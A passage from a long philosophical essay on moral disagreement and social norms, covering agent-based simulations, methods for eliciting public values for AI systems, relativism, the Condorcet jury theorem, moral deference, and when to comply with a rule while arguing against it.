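| Social experience (−3 to 3) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Private information kept back | 0% | almost 0% | 25% |

Social experience is the total payoff from an agent's own choice and other agents' reactions to it. Each figure is an average over ten runs of 30,000 steps.

The extra information in the first society evidently didn't help, but the increase in accepted explanations was only two percentage points. Tzeng and colleagues call the effect large because the results hardly varied from run to run, but that doesn't mean it made a large difference to the agents. Obedience may also partly explain the improvement in social experience. Exanna's agents received more punishments than the others at first, and then learned to depart from their own goals.

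Exanna's agents also knew what kind of agent they were talking to, whereas Bella may have to guess what Alice cares about. If she guesses correctly, she can choose the reasons Alice will like best, which may not be the ones Bella acted on. Tzeng and colleagues mention that when two freedom-loving agents meet, one leaves the risk of infection out of its explanation to the other. A person who valued freedom might still want to know about the risk before deciding how to use that freedom, so an explanation can win agreement by leaving out a fact that would have changed the listener's mind.

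### Courts and other institutions

If Ana, Ben and the baker can't agree about their father's promise, they can go to court. A judge hears all three of them, so one person learns about both the promise and the loan. Unlike a private conversation between Ana and Ben, the judge's decision is also public, so other landlords learn the rule and learn that other people can know it too.

But a court hears only the disputes that somebody can afford to bring, and it answers only the question it is asked. If the baker wins because he had borrowed against his shop, a florist who borrowed nothing still has to guess whether she would win. An appeal might take three years, and the baker's shop may close before it is decided.

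Legislatures can settle many cases at once, but they can also make a disagreement worse. Gaus warns that when politicians turn a deeply disputed view of justice into law, the losing side may come to despise the law and wait for the next election to impose its own view. The philosopher John Locke, as Gaus reads him, thought people should let common laws settle conflicts between their private judgements, as long as each person could regard those laws as just enough. People can still disagree about how just a law must be to meet that condition.

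### How diversity can produce agreement

People disagree about which rules are just and about how much of their own view they should give up to share rules with others. Gaus (2018) takes up the second disagreement in *Self-organizing moral systems*. He argues that social contract theories assume a single answer about how much to give up and then design a compromise from above.

Gaus instead explores agent-based models, which simulate many individuals who each follow their own rule of choice. Each agent has its own view of justice, including how important it is to agree with others. The agents respond to one another's decisions, and nobody designs the result. Alf and Betty's disagreement on the ward about whether to speak to patients or relatives first is the same kind of situation with only two people.

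A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the two views combine. Betty thinks rule B is more just than rule A by g points. She also gives a rule up to w points for being shared, in proportion to how many people follow it. If a share s of the others follow A and the rest follow B, she switches to A when

w × s − w × (1 − s) > g, or s > ½ + g/(2w).

If g is 2 and w is 10, Betty switches to A when more than 60% follow it. If g is larger than w, she never switches, because no amount of agreement would make up for the injustice she sees in A.

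Suppose that 55 people in a village of 100 prefer rule A and 45 prefer rule B. Everyone starts with the rule they prefer and switches if at least 60 others follow the other one. Neither rule has 60 followers, so nobody switches and the village stays divided.

Suppose instead that B's supporters differ in how many others must follow A before they switch. One switches when 55 others do, another when 56 do, and so on up to the most stubborn, who switches only when all 99 others do. The first switches immediately, which brings the number following A to 56. The second then switches, and the process continues until all 100 follow A. The whole village agrees even though B's supporters are more stubborn on average than before, waiting for 77 others instead of 60.

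Gaus reports that in his models, too, more diversity sometimes makes agreement more likely. He explains elsewhere that a shared rule becomes more attractive with each person who adopts it, so early converts bring in later ones. A diverse population more often has someone ready to adopt the rule next.

Variety among the villagers doesn't always unite them. If the villager who was waiting for 60 others had waited for 61, only five people would have switched, and the village would have stayed divided 60 to 40. The sociologist Mark Granovetter found the same sensitivity in a 1978 model of riots, in which changing one person's threshold could reduce a riot to a single broken window. The outcome also depends on what people differ about. If 20 of B's supporters thought A so unjust that they would never accept it, greater variety among the other 25 couldn't unite the village.

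The villagers also know exactly how many people follow each rule. If they misjudged this as badly as people misjudge each other's views on women's work or the climate, the first convert might never switch. They all end up with A because it started with more supporters, not because anyone discovered it was better.

Gaus favours an order in which some basic rules apply to everyone and others apply only within smaller networks of people who have problems to solve together. The 20 who could never accept A might then keep B among themselves, provided the rule was about something like Sunday trading and not which side of the road to drive on.

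### Living together without shared goals

Leibo and colleagues, many of whom work at Google DeepMind, also deny that a society needs its members to want the same things. They reject the idea that people share some deep goal and disagree only because they misunderstand one another. In their view, societies work despite disagreements that argument cannot resolve, because they have ways of preventing and settling conflicts, including a shared sense of what is appropriate.

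"A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence" describes people's sense of what is appropriate as dependent on context, partly arbitrary, mostly automatic, open to change, and supported by sanctions. It proposes that people use this sense by continuing familiar patterns, much as a language model continues a text. For example, a man at a stranger's funeral judges how loudly to speak by remembering other funerals, or films of funerals, and doing what seems to come next, rather than calculating it. He can do this with a few good precedents, even if he doesn't share or know every mourner's values.

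The precedents that friends follow can be private. For example, two friends who take turns paying for dinner have a rule that nobody else needs to know, and either of them can help change it. What is appropriate between strangers depends on how the whole group reacts, so a single person can't change it.

The theory explains well why people find ordinary manners so easy. It is less useful when the precedents are bad, since someone who continues patterns will also continue cruel ones. Leibo and colleagues accept that a sense of appropriateness can stabilize bad behaviour. They describe the language model as a useful way to think about people, and don't claim that the brain really contains one.

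Leibo and colleagues apply the theory to artificial agents with the example of a cleaning robot. In 2016, AI safety researchers worried that nobody could specify everything such a robot should leave alone. It should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but not a stray phone. Leibo and colleagues point out that a language model has already learned that a phone is more likely to belong to someone, so people could tell a robot controlled by one to behave like a human cleaner. But if the grandmother in one flat collects wrappers for her collages, the robot can't infer from general patterns that it should keep them. It has to learn this from her, and still throw wrappers away in other flats.

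### What a ranking of preferences leaves out

An artificial agent that learns what people care about has to record it in some form. Engineers often use preferences, such as someone's choice of one answer or video over another. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that preferences are the wrong form, for three reasons.

Preferences mix values with everything else that affects a choice, including addiction, fashion and pressure from others. If a man works every weekend instead of seeing his children, his choices look the same whether he loves his job or fears his boss. Preferences also leave out reasons. If one group ranks free speech above the removal of harmful posts and another does the opposite, their rankings show the conflict but not the reasons either group could use to persuade the other. Preferences also make social acts look like private tastes.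 Treating a bow to a host as a preference suggests that the person likes bowing and misses that the bow shows respect.

Institutions then lose even more information about what people want. Edelman and colleagues describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes a measure of engagement for the recommendation software, a count of daily users for the company and a revenue figure for the market. The price of tin gave the canner nearly all the information she needed, but a company can't tell from its number of daily users whether people are forming friendships or scrolling compulsively.

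Economists have tried to correct preferences by ignoring choices people make when addicted or badly informed. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody then has to decide what counts as addiction or good information, which the preferences don't settle. They don't think plain written principles are enough either. If a student asks an AI system for take-home exam answers, the instruction "be helpful" could support giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind them.

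Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which record how values relate to reasons, practices and one another. Such a model is meant to work like a grammar, which restricts the form of a sentence without dictating what anyone says. But restricting the form can also exclude some content. One approach they describe would leave out acquiring wealth because it is merely a means to something else. A woman who grew up poor might reply that having her own money is part of living well for her. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

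### Asking the public to write the rules

Some developers have asked the public directly what rules an AI system should follow. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organization, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They trained a language model on the resulting rules and compared it with one trained on the company's own. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias in nine social categories and did about equally well at language and mathematics.

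These tests measured the model's bias and ability, but not whether it did what the 1,000 people had in mind. That would be hard to check for some of their rules. Edelman and colleagues cite one, "The AI should be fun", as a principle that nobody can apply consistently. For example, a joke that suits a quiz would not suit the patient on the cancer ward.

Klingefjord, who co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*, had already tried another method with colleagues in 2024. In Moral Graph Elicitation, a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what one should pay attention to when choosing how to reply, because people asked which advice they preferred might divide over abortion itself, and many of those asked for principles might offer slogans. People who disagree about abortion may still agree that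 the reply should help the girl think clearly or find someone she trusts. Participants then judge which of these considerations would be wiser to follow in which situation.

In a trial with 500 Americans, about 89% felt that the process represented them well. About the same share thought the result was fair, even if other participants hadn't judged their value to be the wisest. That is high acceptance for a question about abortion, but the trial measured participants' opinions of the process, and the girl asking for advice was not a participant.

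## Whether a departure from society's view is a mistake

In a survey in Wuhan, 254 nurses said patients should learn of a poor prognosis, and 119 disagreed. Whether the 119 were mistaken depends on what makes a moral judgement true. On some philosophical accounts, the minority could not have been right, but a survey can't show which account is correct because it only describes what people think.

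### When the group's code decides

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), metaethical relativists believe that the truth or justification of moral judgements is relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. "Polygamy is wrong" could then be true relative to one society and false relative to another, much as driving on the left is legal in Britain and illegal in France. On this view, if a society's code is whatever most members accept, anyone who departs from it is mistaken by definition.

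Relativists usually argue from disagreements that persist even when both sides are reasonable and well informed. They conclude that if neither side has its facts or logic wrong, the two must be judging by different standards. But relativists can accept that argument often settles disputes between people who share a moral framework. Members of one society usually share much of their moral framework, so persistent disagreement supports relativism about different societies better than it supports the view that a person who disagrees with her neighbours must be wrong.

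Relativists also disagree about whose code applies. Suppose an American nurse thinks the family in Jiangsu was wrong not to tell the grandmother her diagnosis. Appraiser relativists test this judgement by the code of the person making it, so the nurse may be right. Agent relativists test it by the code of the people she is judging, so she may be wrong even if everyone in her own society agrees with her.

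### The reformer's objection

Suppose Ruth lives in a colony in 1750 where nearly all free people accept slavery, and she concludes that it is wrong. According to the simple version of relativism, she is mistaken. If her neighbours' grandchildren come to agree with her, slavery becomes wrong at that point. On this view, abolishing it is a change but not an improvement, because no standard applies to both periods.

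Relativists can answer that this objection is circular, since it assumes that slavery is wrong whatever a society accepts. But most of us have more reason to believe that slavery was wrong in 1750 than to believe any argument for relativism.

A better reply distinguishes what people think their code implies from what it actually implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Americans were arguing against slavery before the Civil War, and that progress came when people accepted the implications of values they already held. If Ruth's neighbours believe that nobody may take what another person has earned by working, slavery may violate their own code, in which case Ruth is right even though nearly everyone disagrees with her.

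With this reply, a relativist no longer has to call Ruth mistaken, but must give up the claim that departing from the majority is a mistake by definition. The reply also doesn't help a reformer in a society whose deepest standards exclude some people. She would have to change the standards themselves, and a relativist would have to call her wrong until she succeeded.

Relativists could instead give authority to the standards that reasonable and well-informed members of the society would accept. They would then need to explain why reasonable people outside the society don't count. The philosopher Gilbert Harman took another option for some moral judgements, basing them on an agreement that people have implicitly made with each other. However, weaker people may accept a bad agreement because the alternative is worse, and it would be absurd to claim that enslaved people had agreed to their enslavement.

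It is also unclear which group's view Ruth has to match. If the enslaved people count as members of her society, most members may already oppose slavery. Ruth may also belong to a church that condemns it. A relativist could avoid choosing a group by making moral truth relative to each individual, but then Ruth and a slave owner would each be right by their own standards, and society's view would have no special authority over either.

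### Facts, conditions and commitments

Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's beliefs or preferences. For a realist, the disagreement between Ruth and her neighbours shows that somebody is mistaken, but not who. If two people add up a restaurant bill and get different totals, both have a reason to check the sum, and neither total is correct just because most of the table agrees with it.

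Constructivists think that moral truth depends on people's practical point of view but not necessarily on what they currently believe. Some constructivists ask what people would accept under stated conditions, for example if they were well informed and free to refuse. An enslaved man who was free to refuse would hardly accept a rule that let others own him, so Ruth would be right by this test, even if nobody in the colony had ever asked him. But the result depends heavily on the conditions chosen. If people only had to be well informed, the slave owners might accept the rule.

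Other constructivists start from an agent's commitments. Davia and Palmira discuss two of them in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts at all is committed to Kant's categorical imperative, so an act that violates it is wrong from everybody's point of view, and a whole society can be mistaken. David Velleman argues that all agents want to understand themselves, which gives their moralities a few common themes but lets the rest vary. On his view, a society can be mistaken about the common themes, but on other questions two people may differ without either being wrong.

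### An answer that nobody has reached yet

A related view is that words such as "right" refer to the result of an idealised process of reflection, which neither the individual nor society has completed. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a version of this by comparing moral thinking to calculation. Someone who counts 19 pebbles along one side of a rectangle and 103 along the other has all the information needed to find the total, but doesn't know it until they multiply. Similarly, a person who sees an overseer whip a slave may think nothing of it at first, but later imagine being the slave and conclude that slavery is wrong.

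The comparison also explains how everyone could be mistaken. If a calculator shows 1,959 for 19 × 103, it is wrong because the answer is 1,957, not because other calculators disagree. If 100 calculators each make a mistake 10% of the time, the answer most of them show is excellent evidence of the correct answer, but it doesn't define what is correct. On this view, society's moral judgements are evidence about where reflection would lead.

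We can check a calculator's multiplication by laying out pebbles in a rectangle and counting them. If every calculator added ten to its answers, counting would reveal the fault. We have no obvious equivalent check for moral reflection, because we can only compare one person's reflection with another's.

The result might also depend on the order in which someone hears the arguments. Suppose Ruth would become a pacifist if she read one book first, would support just wars if she read another first, and would stick to her conclusion in either case. There would be two idealised results and no obvious reason to prefer one. Two people might also reach different conclusions after reflection. Yudkowsky allows that people who use the same moral word might be asking different questions, in which case neither person's answer would be a mistake about the other's question.

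### A hundred and one judges

If society's view is evidence, we need to know how much weight to give it. The classic argument for giving it a lot is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, the theorem applies when a group chooses between two possible answers by majority vote. Each judge must be right more often than not, and the judges must be independent, meaning that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

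Suppose each judge is right 55% of the time. With three judges, the chance that all are right is 0.55³, or about 17%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 41%. The majority is therefore right about 57% of the time, slightly more often than any one judge. For 101 judges who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(101, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101,

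where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. If p is 0.55, this comes to about 84%. With 1,001 judges it would be over 99.9%.

By the same formula, a majority is less reliable than a single judge if each judge does worse than chance. If each of 101 judges is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, and a larger group's majority is right even less often.

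According to *Voting in Search of the Public Good*, a large enough group is extremely likely to choose the better policy if its members vote on their own judgement, not with a faction, and their average chance of being right is slightly better than even. Because only the average matters, some members can do no better than chance.

The size of the majority matters too. If independent judges are each right 55% of the time, each additional vote in the margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. A vote of 56 to 45 has a margin of 11, which gives odds of about 9 to 1. Someone who had been 90% sure of the opposite, with good reason and on separate evidence, should now be undecided. A vote of 506 to 495 would be equally strong evidence, because its margin is the same.

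The nurses in Wuhan had a margin of 135. If they were independent judges of this kind, the odds that the majority was right would be about 580 billion to 1. A survey at four hospitals can't justify that much confidence about a moral question, so at least one of the assumptions must be badly wrong.

### Shared mistakes

The nurses had probably gone through similar training, worked under some of the same physicians and heard the same arguments from relatives. Even a little copying can remove most of the reliability that the theorem predicts a majority will gain from its size. Suppose that in a country of millions, each person forms an independent view nine times out of ten and otherwise adopts the view of the same newspaper columnist. Both the independent views and the columnist's are right 55% of the time. When the columnist is wrong, each reader is right with a probability of 0.9 × 0.55 =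 49.5%, so the majority is almost certainly wrong too. When she is right, that probability rises to 59.5%, and the majority is almost certainly right. The majority is therefore right about 55% of the time, no more often than the columnist.

People can also share a mistake without copying anyone. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List point out that jurors usually see one shared body of evidence. If a guilty man's lies would fool anybody, adding jurors won't help. In the same way, a prejudice that everyone learnt as a child affects all their judgements.

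Suppose that 101 judges are each right 65% of the time on three quarters of moral questions, but only 25% of the time on the rest because of a common prejudice. Each is still right 55% of the time overall:

0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.55.

However, the majority is now right about 75% of the time instead of 84%. It is almost always right on the first kind of question and almost always wrong on the second, so adding a million judges wouldn't raise its accuracy above 75%. A large majority doesn't help tell the two kinds apart, because the prejudice produces large majorities too.

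This example also illustrates the tension between independence and competence that Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) call fundamental in *Jury Theorems*. Across all the questions, the judges are better than chance but not independent. On the questions the prejudice affects, they may be independent, but they are worse than chance.

It is hard to establish whether people answer moral questions better than chance, since we would need to know the right answers. In a review of Sarah McGrath's book *Moral Knowledge*, Phillips (2020) quotes her observation that the claim that slavery is unjust would once have seemed obviously false to countless people who understood it well, which is unlikely to be true of 1 + 1 = 2. Phillips thinks the comparison with arithmetic is more favorable for simpler moral claims, such as that we have a reason not to do something if it would cause pain. Majorities may therefore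 be more reliable about which considerations matter than about how to weigh them, particularly when most people benefit from weighing them one way.

The theorem also fits badly with relativism. *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy* argues that if convention or the majority determines what is right, voters can't be expected to be both competent and sincere. The retired librarian who hates noise would be sincere if she voted that whistling on a bus is wrong, but to vote for the correct answer she would have to predict how everyone else will vote. If every voter did that, the vote would no longer measure what any of them thinks about whistling.

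For a realist, society's view deserves some weight, but much less than the number of people who hold it suggests. It deserves more when people reached it independently, from different positions and with little to gain from it. A majority's judgements can contradict each other, and when they do, at least one of them is false.

### Taking someone's word for it

A person who trusts other people's judgement more than her own could adopt theirs. Accepting a moral judgement because others hold it, without seeing the reasons for it oneself, is called moral deference. In Davia and Palmira's example, Luc believes that Tartu is in Estonia because Sarah, who knows a lot about geography, told him so. This seems fine, but it seems odd for John to believe that eating meat is permissible because Stephanie told him so, even if she has thought hard about ethics.

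McGrath uses this difference to challenge realists in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). If some moral facts are hard to discover, some people should be better than others at discovering them, and trusting these people should seem no stranger than trusting a geographer. Davia and Palmira think the puzzle is just as difficult for Korsgaard and anyone else who believes that the answers to moral questions don't depend on whom you ask.

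The puzzle concerns only what McGrath calls pure deference. If John wants to give to whichever charity saves the most lives and Stephanie tells him which one that is, he relies on her for a fact, not a moral principle. If he asks her to grade an essay because he dislikes the student, he relies on her being less biased. Neither case seems odd. Deference is pure when both people know the same facts and can think equally clearly. Davia and Palmira argue that pure deference seems odd because someone who defers to an equal has no good reason to prefer the equal's answer to their own.

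### Knowing what is right without knowing why

Hills (2013) argues in *Moral Testimony* that deference lacks understanding. People who understand why something is right can follow an explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reasons, identify the reasons behind the conclusion, and do both in similar cases. This takes practice, as learning to swim does, so being told the answer isn't enough.

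Suppose a senior colleague tells a new nurse to speak to patients before speaking to their relatives, but doesn't explain why. The nurse can follow this rule when a patient is conscious, but if a patient is unconscious, she can't tell whether to wait or to speak to the relatives, because that depends on the rule's purpose.

Hills also argues that an act has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told him it was right does the right thing, but his act lacks moral worth. Julia Markovits disagrees because she thinks moral advice can itself be a good reason to act, just as a good doctor's recommendation is a good reason to take a medicine. Hills replies that this makes it hard to explain what the adviser has that the person following the advice lacks.

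The contrast between deferring and thinking for oneself may also make understanding seem harder to pass on than it is. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce understanding when the speaker and listener work together. The new nurse could ask what the rule is for, try it on the case of the unconscious patient, and let her colleague correct her.

Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, worries instead about character. Someone who believes on trust that he should help the poor may feel no urge to do it, and the belief may have little connection with the rest of what he thinks and feels. But Howell accepts that deference, even when second best, can be the right choice almost every time if the alternative is a serious risk of doing wrong.

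David Enoch's argument in *A Defense Of Moral Deference* (2014) centres on this risk. He argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, so they are sometimes required to defer to someone more reliable. Suppose a nurse judges a certain kind of case correctly 70% of the time and her colleague does so 90% of the time. Over 50 such cases, she can expect to make 15 mistakes if she relies on her own judgement and five if she follows her colleague. She would find it hard to justify the ten extra mistakes to the patients affected by saying that she was developing her moral understanding.

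Enoch still finds deference suspect, and he explains this by the emotions that normally accompany moral judgements. A good friend visits a hospital patient because the patient is lonely, not because visiting is right. A person who defers may know that an act is right without responding to what makes it right. This explains why deference can be disappointing in a friend and still be the best choice for a nurse with 50 patients.

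Hills and Enoch disagree less than it may seem. Hills accepts that people with poor moral judgement may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. She mentions Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it, so he should believe the women who tell him certain men are sexist, even when he can't see why.

### Knowing that one's own view is partial

A person mostly lacks facts about other people's circumstances, not moral principles, and none of these philosophers objects to taking someone's word for facts. To see what she and Ben owed the baker, Ana needed to hear about his loan, not to understand anything new about promises. If she suspects that the higher rent is influencing her, she can also ask someone who has nothing to gain, as John did with the essay.

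When the gap concerns moral principles, knowing that her view is partial gives her a reason to listen, but not to adopt the majority's view. Peter should defer to the women because they have more experience of sexism than he does, not because there are more of them. In Ruth's colony, someone unsure about slavery would have learnt more from a few enslaved people than from polling every free person. Jones and Schroeter (2014) warn that people who trust themselves too much and refuse to rely on others at all can damage or even derail the conversations in which people work out together what to do. This gives Peter a reason to take the women's word seriously while he is still learning to see what they see.

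Minimising the risk of wrongdoing can also mean departing from the majority. Suppose a man thinks there is a 30% chance that eating meat is seriously wrong, although most people around him think it is fine. He might give it up, since nobody thinks eating lentils is wrong. He can do this without believing that the majority is mistaken. If society required him to do something he thought might be wrong, neither option would be safe, and he would have to compare how likely and how serious each mistake was.

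A person who defers to the majority and reports its view as her own also misleads others without noticing, because they will count her as another independent judge. She can avoid this by telling them what she first thought and why she decided to trust someone else.

### Complying while arguing for change

Someone can follow a rule without adopting the views of the people who believe in it. A nurse who thinks patients should hear bad news before their families do may still follow her ward's practice of leaving the news to the family. If she also argues for a different rule at every staff meeting, her colleagues can still learn from what she thinks.

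She has several reasons to comply that don't depend on the rule being right. Her colleagues and the families rely on it, the ward may do better with one imperfect rule than with a different rule for every nurse, and she may be the one who is mistaken. If she followed the rule but said openly that she disagreed, her colleagues could reconsider it without having to deal with a family that had heard two different stories. Keeping her disagreement to herself would serve none of these reasons better, and it could mislead people about how much support the rule has, as it does in the club whose members hate ties.

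These reasons become weaker as the harm of complying grows. If Ruth's colony taxed sugar unfairly, she could pay the tax and campaign against it. If the law required her to return a man who had escaped from slavery, complying would make her part of the wrong she opposed, and no later reform could give him back the years he lost. The chance that she was mistaken about slavery would be a poor reason to hand him over.

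Most cases are less clear than this. The nurse could follow the ward's rule for months while arguing against it, until a patient asked her directly whether he was dying. She might be able to fetch the physician, or ask the patient what he wanted to know and whom he wanted with him. But if she told him he would recover, she would be deceiving him herself, and she couldn't justify that by promising to raise the matter at the next meeting.
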